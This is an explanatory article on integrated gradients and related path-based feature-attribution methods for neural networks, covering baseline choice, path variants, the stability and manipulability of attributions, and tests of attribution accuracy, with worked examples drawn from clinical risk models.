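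*Group-Sparse Manifold-Aware Integrated Gradients for Multimodal Transformers on EHR Trajectories* (Amirahmadi, Etminani and Ohlsson, 2026) instead uses the mean embedding, computed from the validation data, as the baseline. This is meant to keep the points between the baseline and the patient close to typical records. The paper tests the method on transformers that predict new cases of heart failure in MIMIC-IV, a large collection of US hospital records, and early death in a dataset called MDC.

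Using the mean embedding as the baseline improved both measures of faithfulness. *Comprehensiveness* is how much the prediction falls when the codes with the highest attributions are removed, and should be high. *Sufficiency* is how much it falls when only those codes are kept, and should be low. The mean embedding is still not a neutral baseline. It doesn't correspond to any actual diagnosis, and codes with embeddings close to it tend to get small attributions.

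The second part of their method addresses the long lists of small attributions that clinicians find hard to read. It follows the same straight line but spaces the points according to α = t^θ, where t runs evenly from 0 to 1. A θ above 1 puts more points near the baseline, and a θ below 1 puts more near the patient. For each patient, the method chooses the θ that minimises

Σ over codes of √(Σ_d a_d²)

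where a_d is the attribution of dimension d of the code's embedding. This sum tends to be small when a few codes get most of the credit. The new spacing reduced it by 9–18%, with negligible change in comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

In an exact calculation, the spacing doesn't change a path method's result, because the formula multiplies each slope by the speed at that point. The reduction must therefore come from numerical error or from averaging the slopes without that correction. In the example F = 2a + b + ab, with a baseline of (0, 0), an uncorrected average with θ = 2 gives each feature 2.67 instead of 3. The total falls 11% short of 6, but the credit is no more concentrated than before. Anyone who uses this method should therefore check completeness and count how many codes it takes to account for most of the prediction.

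## What goes wrong between the baseline and the input?

Integrated gradients averages the network's gradients at points between the baseline and the patient's data, and many of these points could never occur as real inputs. For example, the midpoint between a black image and a chest X-ray is the X-ray at half brightness, and the midpoint between a patient without diabetes and a patient with it has a diabetes indicator halfway between no and yes. The network isn't trained on such inputs, so its behaviour there may be arbitrary, yet it still affects the attribution.

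An invented network shows how badly this can turn out. Let d be 1 for patients with a certain diagnosis and 0 for everyone else, let a and b be two laboratory results on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the score be

F(d, a, b) = d + 12d(1 − d)(a − b)

Every real patient has a d of 0 or 1, so the second term vanishes, the score equals d, and the laboratory results make no difference. For a patient at (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0, 0), all three features equal α on the straight line, and the slopes are 1 for d, 12α(1 − α) for a and −12α(1 − α) for b. Averaging them gives attributions of 1, 2 and −2. They sum to 1, as completeness requires, but each irrelevant test gets an attribution twice the size of the diagnosis's. The dummy axiom doesn't prevent this, because F does depend on a and b when d is 0.5.

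### Atoms that are partly there

With a trained network, it is hard to tell whether a strange attribution comes from the path or from something the network learned. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, avoided this problem by setting the weights by hand. They built 14 networks that each detect one chemical pattern, and found no errors when they tested them on millions of real molecules. With an all-zero baseline, the path gradually brings in all of a molecule's atoms together.

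In one molecule, integrated gradients gave a carbon atom outside the pattern more credit than a nitrogen group inside it. Fading this carbon in or out doesn't change the output when the rest of the molecule is fully present. But when every atom is partly present and the network is close to its decision threshold, the carbon strengthens the signal in a neighbouring atom and so raises the output. Integrated gradients includes the gradients from this short part of the path in the carbon's credit.

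For that pattern, the problem affected only two molecules. For another pattern, the method failed to rank all the relevant atoms above the others in about 15% of cases. Matuszek and colleagues also built a second version of one network that made the same predictions on real molecules but passed redundant messages between atoms. In this version, irrelevant atoms received some of the attribution. They don't claim that trained networks often behave like this.

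### Steep slopes beside the path

Heatmaps from integrated gradients often have specks of colour far from the object. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, traced some of this noise to the straight path from the baseline to the input. They found that the whole gradient was an order of magnitude larger than the slope of the score along this path. Most of the gradient is therefore perpendicular to the path, so nearby images off the path score much higher or lower.

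The part of the gradient perpendicular to the line adds nothing to the total attribution, because the positive and negative contributions of different pixels cancel. Those contributions still remain in the attributions of individual pixels, as they did for a and b in the invented network. They would largely average out if the gradient pointed in unrelated directions at different points on the line. In practice, the gradients at different points are similar, so the noise accumulates.

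### A short stretch that supplies most of the total

The score may also change over only a small part of the line. In one image that Kapishnikov and colleagues examined, the score had almost stopped changing by α = 0.3, so nearly all of the total attribution came from versions of the image at less than a third of its normal brightness. Over the remaining 70% of the line, the gradient stayed large but its component along the line was close to zero, so this part contributed almost nothing but noise. In ordinary saturation, by contrast, the whole gradient is close to zero.

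The output can level off along the line from the baseline to the input. This is especially common with probabilities, which flatten out near 0 and 1, but it can happen with logits too. Plotting the output against α takes almost no computation and shows where on the line the attribution comes from.

### When the whole path is flat

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, a paper on explaining language models, give an example in which no part of the line contributes. A single ReLU unit computes

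f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2)

In one example, a network computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), the baseline is (−1, −1) and the input is (0, 0). On the line between them, the value inside the ReLU rises from −4 to −2. It stays negative, so the gradients are zero all along the line and both attributions are zero. But raising x₁ from 0 to 2.1 would give an output of 0.1. Pramanik and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients can miss features that influence the output.

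This result breaks no axiom. The output is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so completeness requires the attributions to sum to 0, and sensitivity applies only when the outputs differ. The problem is the choice of baseline. Explaining why the unit is off calls for a baseline where it is on, such as (2, 2), where the output is 2. Each feature then gets −1, which correctly divides the drop from 2 to 0.

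Their own method adds a measure of how fast the slopes change, but in this example that measure is also zero, because the function is flat around the input. One finds out how close a patient is to a threshold by changing the inputs and running the network again.

### Reweighting the line

Every path between the same two endpoints gives the same total attribution, so changing the path can only move credit from one feature to another. Kavak and Wachinger (2026) point out in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* that credit can move only if features interact. In the earlier example, 2a + b + ab, only the 2 units from the interaction can move.

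Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, keep the straight line but average over baselines drawn from it. They show that this is equivalent to weighting each slope, with a weight of α if the baselines are spread evenly. The variance due to random gradient noise falls to a third.

In a linear model, the same weights halve every attribution. Halving alone would cut the variance to a quarter, so the noise has grown by about 15% relative to the attributions. The attributions also no longer sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the original baseline.

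### Guided integrated gradients

The method that Kapishnikov and colleagues propose lets the network's slopes determine the path:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the features that haven't reached their final values, pick the 10% with the smallest slopes, ignoring sign.
3. Move only those features towards their final values, and credit each with its slope times its movement.
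4. Compute the gradient again and repeat until every feature has arrived.

In the invented network, the slopes for tests a and b are zero at the baseline, so a and b move first, while the diagnosis d is still 0. Then d moves alone. The attributions are 1 for the diagnosis and 0 for each test, which is correct for real patients.

The method still satisfies completeness, sensitivity, dummy and implementation invariance, and Kapishnikov and colleagues prove a form of symmetry. They leave additivity, a part of linearity, for further study, but it fails in a small example. For the two-drug model ab, with both features going from 0 to 1, the slopes are tied throughout and each drug gets ½. Adding 0.01a to the model moves about half of the credit from b to a. Because b now has the smaller slope at the start, it moves all the way first and gets 0, while a gets 1.01. Linearity would require 0.51 for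 a and 0.50 for b.

The path also depends on the units of measurement. Recording age in months instead of years makes the model's gradient with respect to age smaller, so age moves earlier along the path and its attribution can change. Pixels share one unit, so this matters less for images than for patient records.

Kapishnikov and colleagues measured the gains by scoring how well the attributions separated pixels inside a region that people had marked from pixels outside it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On everyday photographs with one standard network, the score rose from 0.655 to 0.712. On 165 photographs of retinas, the only medical dataset in the study, it fell from 0.833 to 0.619, below the 0.643 of a simple edge detector. Forcing the path back to the straight line at 20 evenly spaced points raised the retinal score to 0.863.

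### Blur paths and IG²

In 2020, Shawn Xu and colleagues proposed replacing the dimmed images on the path with blurred ones. The path starts at a heavily blurred copy of the image, which gradually sharpens. At each step, the method credits every pixel with its slope times its change in value. A blurred photograph is arguably a more natural input than a very dark one, and the user no longer has to choose a colour for the baseline.

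This path doesn't depend on the network, so attributions along it still satisfy linearity, completeness and implementation invariance. They no longer satisfy symmetry, because two pixels with the same starting and final values can take different routes if their neighbours differ. An unchanged pixel can also get credit, as the unchanged drug did on the earlier detour.

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, build the path starting from the input. They choose a reference image from a different class, such as a healthy retina for a diseased one. Then they alter the input in small steps, each in the direction that most quickly brings the network's internal representation closer to that of the reference. The final image becomes the baseline, and the software adds up the gradients along the steps. Because the process starts from the patient's own retina, it avoids some of the problems of comparing two people's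 blood vessels. But the steps follow whatever the network responds to, so the baseline may not look like a healthy eye.

IG² does not satisfy linearity, because its path depends on the network. It also does not guarantee implementation invariance, because it uses the internal representation from the network's second-to-last layer, where two networks with identical outputs can have different values.

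### Large patterns first

Among the path methods published in 2025 and 2026, the one with the strongest results against earlier ones is *spectral integrated gradients*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. It introduces the broad structure of an image before the detail, as a blur path does, but it can start from any baseline:

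1. Subtract the baseline from the image, separately for each colour channel, to get a grid of differences.
2. Apply singular value decomposition, which splits the grid into a sum of simple patterns and gives each one a size.
3. Add the patterns to the baseline in order of size, with some overlap. By default, the largest comes in over the first 40% of the path. A pattern half that size comes in between 30% and 70%, and the smallest arrive at the end.
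4. At each step, credit every pixel with its slope times its change.

With complete overlap, all the patterns grow together, so the path is the straight line again. The default path takes about 16% longer to compute than the straight one.

Completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance still hold because the path depends only on the image and the baseline. Kim and colleagues prove that rotating or mirroring an image rotates or mirrors its attributions in the same way, provided the network's output doesn't change. The 2017 symmetry axiom is a different property, and it fails here for the same reason it fails on a blur path.

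Pixels that are the same in the baseline and the input can also get credit. Suppose a two-by-two image differs from the baseline by 2 and 1 in the top row and by 1 and 0 in the bottom row. The largest pattern moves the unchanged pixel by 0.35, and the second pattern moves it back.

Kim and colleagues compared the methods on three sets of photographs, with three networks for each set. They inserted pixels in order of attribution, then deleted them in the same order. The score is the network's average confidence during insertion minus its average confidence during deletion. The last column shows how many of the nine scores were higher than the straight line's.

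| Method | What changes first | Main properties given up | Better than the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided integrated gradients | Features with the smallest slopes | Linearity, independence from units | 6 of 9 |
| Blur path | Broad shapes | Symmetry, zero credit for unchanged pixels | 8 of 9 |
| IG² | Features that separate the image from the reference | Linearity, implementation invariance | 6 of 9 |
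| Spectral | Largest patterns | Symmetry, zero credit for unchanged pixels | 9 of 9 |

The spectral method scored highest of all ten methods in seven of the nine cases. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it scored between 0.34 and 0.38, compared with 0.16 to 0.24 for the straight line.

*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) uses a second network that generates images to keep the path close to realistic ones. On ImageNet, this method did no better than the straight line, with results differing by less than 0.01 for each network tested. If unrealistic inputs were the main source of error, one would expect a larger gain, unless the generated images were poor.

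Other variants use the network's predictions to choose the path. *FRInGe* alters the input so that the prediction moves in even steps towards equal probabilities for all classes, which avoids spending most of the steps where the prediction doesn't change. It reports a clear gain on one measure and competitive results on others.

### Are cleaner heatmaps more accurate?

Guided integrated gradients produces clean heatmaps partly by design. It approximates the path that minimizes the sum of the contributions' absolute values. Such a path produces a tidy heatmap even if the network relies on scattered texture. Kim and colleagues say that their path is optimal only for reproducing the image from few patterns, which doesn't guarantee a correct explanation.

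A heatmap can also be tidy because it ignores the prediction. Kavak and Wachinger tested guided backpropagation, an older method that fails the sensitivity axiom. Its highest-scoring pixel lay on the object in 84% of images, compared with 71% for integrated gradients. But when they used it to explain a different class, the heatmap barely changed, because it outlined the object regardless of the network's prediction. The similarity between the heatmaps for the two classes was 0.98, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.61 for integrated gradients.

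Guided integrated gradients had mixed results in the same study. Its highest-scoring pixel lay on the object in 82% of images. Deleting its top pixels reduced the network's confidence faster than deleting those chosen using the straight-line path, but inserting its top pixels restored confidence slightly less well.

Kavak and Wachinger also tested whether the curve of a path matters. They took two methods that use image generators to build curved paths from random noise, and replaced each path with a straight line between the same endpoints. For one generator, the straight line did better in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3. For the other, it did better in 10 and worse in 13. Much of the reported gain from such methods therefore seems to come from replacing the black baseline with noise. Averaging straight lines from 16 random-noise baselines, which requires no generator, ranked first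 among 15 methods on seven of nine measures.

This criticism applies less to the spectral method, which Kavak and Wachinger did not test. Kim and colleagues used the same black baseline for the spectral and straight-line paths, so the path must account for the difference in results. They also found gains in tests that didn't involve removing pixels. So there is decent evidence that a better path can make heatmaps of photographs more accurate as well as cleaner, though nobody has yet compared the spectral path with an average over noise baselines.

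Little of this applies to patient records. Blurring needs neighbouring pixels, and laboratory tests have no natural neighbours. In a small trial on text, the spectral method nearly matched the straight line's results only with a large overlap, which makes the two paths nearly the same. Averaging over many reference patients doesn't remove the problem of half a diagnosis either. In the invented network, using reference patients without the diagnosis whose test results average 0.5 only halves the false credit, from 2 and −2 to 1 and −1. Shapley values, which never use a d of 0.5, give both tests zero credit.

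## Do attributions survive small changes to the input or the model?

A small change in a patient's data can move all the attribution from one feature to another, even if the prediction stays the same. Suppose a risk score equals the worse of two kidney test results, F = max(a, b), and the baseline is (0, 0). For a patient with results of (1.01, 1), a is larger than b along the whole straight line from the baseline to those results, so the slope is 1 for a and 0 for b. Integrated gradients attributes the full score of 1.01 to a and nothing to b. If the hospital repeats the tests and gets (1, 1.01), the score is still 1.01, but the method attributes all of it to b.

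Both attributions correctly describe how the score rose along the line. But a doctor who compared them might think the patient's condition had changed, when the difference was only measurement noise. Shapley values barely change, with a getting 0.51 and b getting 0.50 before the repeat, and the reverse after it. Integrated gradients is less stable here because it depends on slopes, which can change abruptly, while Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs, which change gradually in any ordinary network.

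### When do attributions change gradually?

An attribution is *Lipschitz continuous* if it never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Lundstrom and colleagues show that attributions may lack this property when a network contains ReLUs or takes maximums. Their example is the function |a − b| with a baseline of (0, 0). The attribution to a is −1 at (1, 1.005) and 1 at (1, 0.995). The output is only 0.005 at both points, and b's attribution nearly cancels a's.

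If the gradient itself changes gradually, so do the attributions. Let M be the steepest slope for feature i, L the fastest rate at which the gradient changes, and rᵢ the range of values that feature i can take. Then for any two inputs x and y with the same baseline,

|IGᵢ(x) − IGᵢ(y)| ≤ (M + rᵢL/2) × ‖x − y‖

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the inputs. The term with M covers the change in how far feature i moves from the baseline, and the term with L covers the change in slopes along the line. The factor of ½ arises because a point at fraction α of the line shifts only α times as far as the input does, and α averages ½. The earlier logit 2a + b + ab meets the condition. With b at 2, raising a from 1 to 1.01 changes its attribution only from 3 to 3.03.

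A kink doesn't always cause a jump. The kidney score's attributions jump because the line from the baseline (0, 0) runs almost exactly along the kink, which lies where a = b. From a baseline of (0, 0.5), the line approaches the kink at an angle, and the repeat measurement changes the attributions only slightly, from 0.02 and 0.49 to 0 and 0.51.

### Images altered to change their explanation

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 photographs that a network classified correctly and searched for changes too small to see that would keep the predicted label but alter the heatmap as much as possible. One version of the attack reduced the importance of the top-ranked pixels, another shifted the heatmap's centre, and a third moved attribution into a chosen region. They tested the attacks on plain gradients, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients (with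 100 steps and an average image as the baseline), and could greatly change the heatmaps from all three.

The label can stay the same while the score changes, however, and completeness then requires the attributions to change too. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, ruled out this explanation by also holding the network's outputs nearly constant. They altered each image to minimise

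‖heatmap − target‖² + γ × ‖change in outputs‖²

where the target is a heatmap of the attacker's choice and γ sets the balance between the two aims. For each of six methods, including integrated gradients, they altered 100 photographs, using the heatmap of a different photograph as the target. The new heatmaps closely resembled the targets. No label changed, and the median change in the outputs was around 0.001 for every method. In one demonstration, the heatmap spelled out "this explanation was manipulated".

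### Is the method or the network at fault?

Dombrowski and colleagues blame the network's curvature for unstable attributions. All the images with the same score form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it leaves the score unchanged but turns the gradient. They prove that the change in the gradient's direction is at most the surface's maximum curvature multiplied by the distance travelled along it.

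The proof covers only plain gradients, but the remedy they derive from it also worked for integrated gradients. When computing the explanation, they replace every ReLU with a smooth function:

softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

The larger β is, the closer this comes to a ReLU. The kidney score can be written as b + ReLU(a − b), so the remedy applies to it too:

| β | Attributions at (1.01, 1) | Attributions at (1, 1.01) |
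|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.63 and 0.38 | 0.38 and 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 and 0.07 | 0.07 and 0.94 |
| No smoothing | 1.01 and 0 | 0 and 1.01 |

Dombrowski and colleagues found that a β of about 1 works well, and that smoothed explanations are much harder to manipulate, even for an attacker who knows about the smoothing. However, the attributions then explain a smoother network than the one in use. For a patient at (2, 1), the kidney score is 2, but with β = 1, a gets 1.24 and b gets 0.38, which add up to 1.62 instead of 2.

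The fault therefore lies partly with the network, whose function has sharp bends, and partly with integrated gradients, which is sensitive to those bends because it uses slopes.

Later work showed that someone could also manipulate explanations by changing the model. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) starts from the fact that real data fill only a thin part of the space of possible inputs. A model's predictions on that part don't determine its gradient in directions that lead out of it, so whoever trains the model can choose the gradient in those directions without changing its predictions on real data.

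A supplier could use this freedom to hide a model's reliance on insurance status. Let r be 1 for patients with public insurance and 0 for everyone else, let a be an irrelevant test on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the score be

F(r, a) = r + 6r(1 − r)a

As in the earlier invented network, the second term is zero for every real patient, so the score equals r. But for a patient at (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients attributes 0 to insurance and 1 to the irrelevant test. An auditor could detect this by using a baseline that differs from the patient only in insurance, because insurance then gets the full attribution of 1. For clinical risk models, tampering with the model seems a more realistic threat than altering inputs, because the supplier only has to do it once.

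### Two tests that nearly copy each other

Ordinary retraining can change explanations just as much, without anyone intending it. Suppose a and b are laboratory values that nearly copy each other. Many models will then be almost equally accurate, including the four below. For a patient at (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), all of them predict 2:

| Model | Attribution of a | Attribution of b |
|---|---|---|
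| 2a | 2 | 0 |
| 2b | 0 | 2 |
| a + b | 1 | 1 |
| 3a − b | 3 | −1 |

Even the sign of b's attribution varies between the models. Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this, because the models make different predictions for patients whose two values differ. Such patients are rare, so the data provide little basis for choosing between the models. If both tests have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, the mean squared difference between the predictions 2a and 2b is only 0.08, while each prediction has a variance of 4.

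Each row of the table correctly describes its model. The difference matters if, for example, the laboratory recalibrates test b, because that would not affect the model 2a. But no row shows which test is more informative about the patient's disease.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, observed the same problem in a well-known breast cancer dataset. They trained 50 models made of decision trees, with different random seeds, and ranked the features by their average absolute Shapley value. Two of the features, a perimeter and an area, have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped 48% of the time. Among 20 neural networks, it flipped 40% of the time. To check whether this came from errors in estimating the Shapley values, they explained a single network 20 times, and the order never flipped.

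Explanations can change for reasons other than the random seed. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) reports that changing how a model measures similarity between subjects can alter them even when performance stays similar.

### Why no ranking can satisfy everyone

Caraker and colleagues prove that when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, no ranking of them can have all three of these properties:

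- *Faithful*: if a model relies more on one feature than on another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- *Complete*: the ranking orders every pair of features, without ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom, which is about sums.

The proof needs one premise, the *Rashomon property*: for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. The models 2a and 2b are such a pair. The argument is then short:

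1. Suppose a ranking has all three properties. Because it is complete, it puts either a or b higher. Say it is a.
2. Because it is stable, it also puts a above b for the model 2b.
3. But 2b relies more on b, so a faithful ranking must put b above a, which is a contradiction.

If b is higher instead, the model 2a gives the same contradiction. Caraker and colleagues also verified the theorem with the proof checker Lean. The theorem applies to any measure of importance, including the average size of integrated gradients attributions, but their experiments use other measures.

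The conclusion depends mainly on the premise. Caraker and colleagues argue that the premise holds whenever two features are interchangeable in the data and training is random without being biased towards either one. A retrained model is then equally likely to rely more on either feature.

Correlation alone does not make the order of two features unstable. In a dataset of loans, three pairs of features were correlated, but each pair kept a stable order because one feature was clearly more important. Still, when Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, 68% of the datasets had at least one correlated pair that changed order in more than 10% of the models. The same was true of six of the nine datasets they classed as related to healthcare, though one of those concerns software defects.

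Class imbalance and missing values, both common in clinical data, increased instability in their simulations. With equal numbers of positive and negative cases, 7 of 20 correlated pairs were unstable, but with five negative cases for each positive one, all 20 were. In a separate simulation, deleting 10% of the values at random raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 to 20.

### Averaging over models

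As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. They train many models with different seeds, average each feature's importance across them, and report a tie when the data can't separate two features. Averaging over the models 2a and 2b gives each test an importance of 1.

The main cost is training the extra models. Let Δ be the average gap in importance between two features, and σ the standard deviation of that gap from model to model. To keep the chance of a reversed order below 5%, the number of models must be at least

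2.71 × σ²/Δ²

In synthetic data, averaging 25 models reduced reversals to below 1%. For perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, the formula gives about 120 as the number of models needed, and with 25 the order still reversed about 30% of the time. The paper reports no reversals with 50 models, but this may only be because there were 50 models in total, so every average of 50 could have used the same ones.

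Averaging attributions across training runs also changes what the explanation describes. If a hospital uses the model 2a, which depends only on test a, an average that gives both tests equal credit is wrong about that model. The average describes what training tends to produce, which is useful to a researcher but may mislead an auditor.

A hospital could avoid this conflict by using the average of the models' logits as its risk score. Because integrated gradients is linear in the model, the combined model's attributions are exactly the averages of the separate models' attributions, so they describe the model in use and vary less between retrainings. However, every prediction then requires running all the models.

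Reporting correlated features as a group takes less work. The attributions of a and b sum to 2 in all four models in the table. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the group's total with a warning that the order within the group is unstable.

### A hospital that retrains every year

A fixed model gives the same patient the same attributions every time, so this kind of instability appears only when the hospital replaces the model. If blood pressure was the top risk factor last year and kidney function is this year, the patients may have changed, or the new model may rely on a different one of several correlated features. Caraker and colleagues simulated 50 rounds of retraining, adding 5% noise to the data each time. The rank correlation between feature rankings fell from 1 to 0.65 by round 10 and to 0.18 by round 31, then recovered to 0.42 by round 50. The noise was artificial, so a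 real hospital's rankings could change faster or slower.

To tell the two explanations apart, the hospital can train several models on the same year's data and see how much they differ. For each pair of features, Caraker and colleagues divide the average gap in importance by its standard error and treat the order as unreliable if the ratio is below 1.96. Suppose five models give gaps between a and b of 2, −2, 2, −2 and 2. The average is 0.4 and the standard error is 0.98, so the ratio is 0.41, which is too low for the hospital to say that a matters more. Five models are enough for a quick check, but they can miss smaller real differences.

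Retraining also limits how long an audit remains valid. Suppose a blood test result is correlated with insurance status, and last year's audit found that the model relied on the blood test and not on insurance. This year's model could be just as accurate but rely on insurance instead. Caraker and colleagues call single-model audits like this unreliable because the verdict can depend on the random seed. The verdict may be correct for the model the auditor examined, but it doesn't apply to the next one, so the hospital has to repeat the audit each time it retrains.

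## How can an attribution be tested for accuracy?

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a trained network in advance. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we already knew which features mattered, we would not need to estimate their importance.

People often judge a heatmap by whether it matches what they expect to see. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, and the heatmap highlights a corner of the image, far from the lungs. Either the network relies on a mark in that corner or the attribution method has highlighted the wrong area, and the heatmap alone can't show which. A heatmap that highlights the lungs is also inconclusive, because the network may rely on the mark while the method favours high-contrast areas. Comparing a heatmap with human expectations, including doctors' markings,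 therefore tests the network and the explanation together.

Researchers have developed several tests that don't depend on human expectations:

| Test | Procedure | Failure it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | Scramble the network's weights and see whether the attributions change. | The attributions reflect the image, not what the network learned. |
| Deletion | Remove the features with the highest attributions and run the network again. | Highly ranked features have little effect on the prediction. |
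| Retraining | Remove those features from all the data and train a new network. | Highly ranked features carry little information that the others lack. |
| Known answer | Build a network or dataset in which one knows what matters. | Irrelevant features get credit, or relevant ones don't. |

### Scrambling the weights

An attribution can describe what a network learned only if it depends on the network's weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and comparing the new heatmap with the original at each stage. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. If a network trained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses produces the same heatmap as one trained on the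 real diagnoses, they argue, the heatmap does not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

Heatmaps from plain gradients changed in both tests, while those from guided backpropagation hardly changed when the weights were randomized. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the absolute sizes of the attributions stayed correlated with the originals. But the rank correlation of the signed attributions fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

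The outline survives because integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average slope by its difference from the baseline. Scrambling the weights changes the slopes but not the differences. Take a linear network with four pixels and a black baseline:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Attribution with trained weights (3, −1, 1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 2 |
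| Attribution with scrambled weights (−2, 1, −1.5, −1) | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −1 |

The heatmaps for the two networks have opposite signs, but they look much the same if signs are ignored, with a strong fourth pixel, a weak third one and nothing elsewhere.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, made this point in reply to an earlier paper from the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They also found a problem with how that paper measured similarity. Nearly 80% of the pixels in its images of handwritten digits are black, so with a black baseline they get an attribution of zero for every network. These shared zeros alone would give two otherwise unrelated sets of absolute attributions a rank correlation of about 0.98.

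When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, randomizing the output layer's weights reduced the correlation to about 0.4, roughly what one would get by multiplying an image by two unrelated sets of random numbers and comparing the results. The sum of the attributions also approached zero, which a heatmap doesn't show if the software rescales every image to full brightness. They say the experiment doesn't show that integrated gradients is untrustworthy, but that their reply doesn't show it is trustworthy either. These results are a practical reason to display the attributions' signs and report their sum.

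### What a randomisation test can miss

Passing the randomization test is weak evidence that an attribution is accurate, because pure noise passes too. Each new draw of noise is unrelated to the last, so the heatmap changes completely. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove a version of this for a common measure of image similarity. Their result means that the test favours methods with noisy heatmaps.

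An accurate method can also appear to fail the randomisation test. Scrambling only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact, and if those pass on no information about the surface of a lake, the layers above can't use it. A correct heatmap then leaves the lake blank before and after the scrambling. Some networks also have connections that carry signals past a layer unchanged, so scrambling that layer may alter the output only moderately. Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly in the randomisation test but clearly outperformed integrated gradients in tests that covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output.

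Researchers still use randomisation, but as one check among several. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which proposes a new attribution method, scrambles the last three layers of an image network as a "complementary diagnostic tool" and cites the criticisms of the test. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) scrambles ten randomly chosen layers instead of working down from the top. The test can expose a method that largely ignores the network, but it can't show which of two methods is more accurate.

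### Removing pixels, with and without retraining

A deletion test replaces the pixels with the highest attributions, often with grey or black, and measures how much the network's score or accuracy drops. But the drop may occur only because the altered images look unlike the training data. Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be, using a network that classified 76.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network, trained from scratch on images altered in the same way, reached 63.5%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the useful information, but the original network couldn't use it because it hadn't been trained on such images.

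They therefore proposed a test called *ROAR* (remove and retrain). For each attribution method, they removed the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, then trained five new networks on the result. A good method should find the pixels whose removal hurts most, so lower accuracy is better. These are the results with 90% of the pixels removed, including those for Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs, and Food 101, a set of food photographs:

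| How pixels were chosen | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Integrated gradients, squared and averaged over noisy copies | 29.4% | 14.9% | 27.8% |

Integrated gradients did worse than random choice on all three datasets, and also did worse when smaller fractions of the input were removed. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result on small photographs, where accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) concludes from its own retraining test that satisfying axioms such as completeness and sensitivity doesn't guarantee a good ranking.

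The poor result is partly due to how signs were handled. Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels from most positive to most negative, so those that counted strongly against the predicted class came last and stayed in the image. When they squared the attributions before ranking, integrated gradients did slightly better than random choice. Squaring and then averaging over 15 noisy copies of each image improved the result much more, for reasons they could not fully explain. Keeping the signs therefore makes integrated gradients do worse in this test, although it helps in the randomisation test.

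A more basic limitation is that retraining produces a different network from the one being explained. If a hospital's model outputs 2a, where a and b are the two laboratory tests that nearly copy each other, a correct attribution gives a all the credit. But if someone removes a and retrains, the new model will use b and be almost as accurate, so the correct attribution fails the retraining test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is gone, which is why they tested several levels of removal.

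Neighbouring pixels are often nearly identical. Removing a smooth patch takes out a pixel along with its neighbours, while removing scattered pixels leaves many of the near copies in place. This may be why *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR and a related test consistently give better scores to blurry attributions. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, smoothing one method's heatmaps raised its score to the level of two methods whose heatmaps were already smooth.

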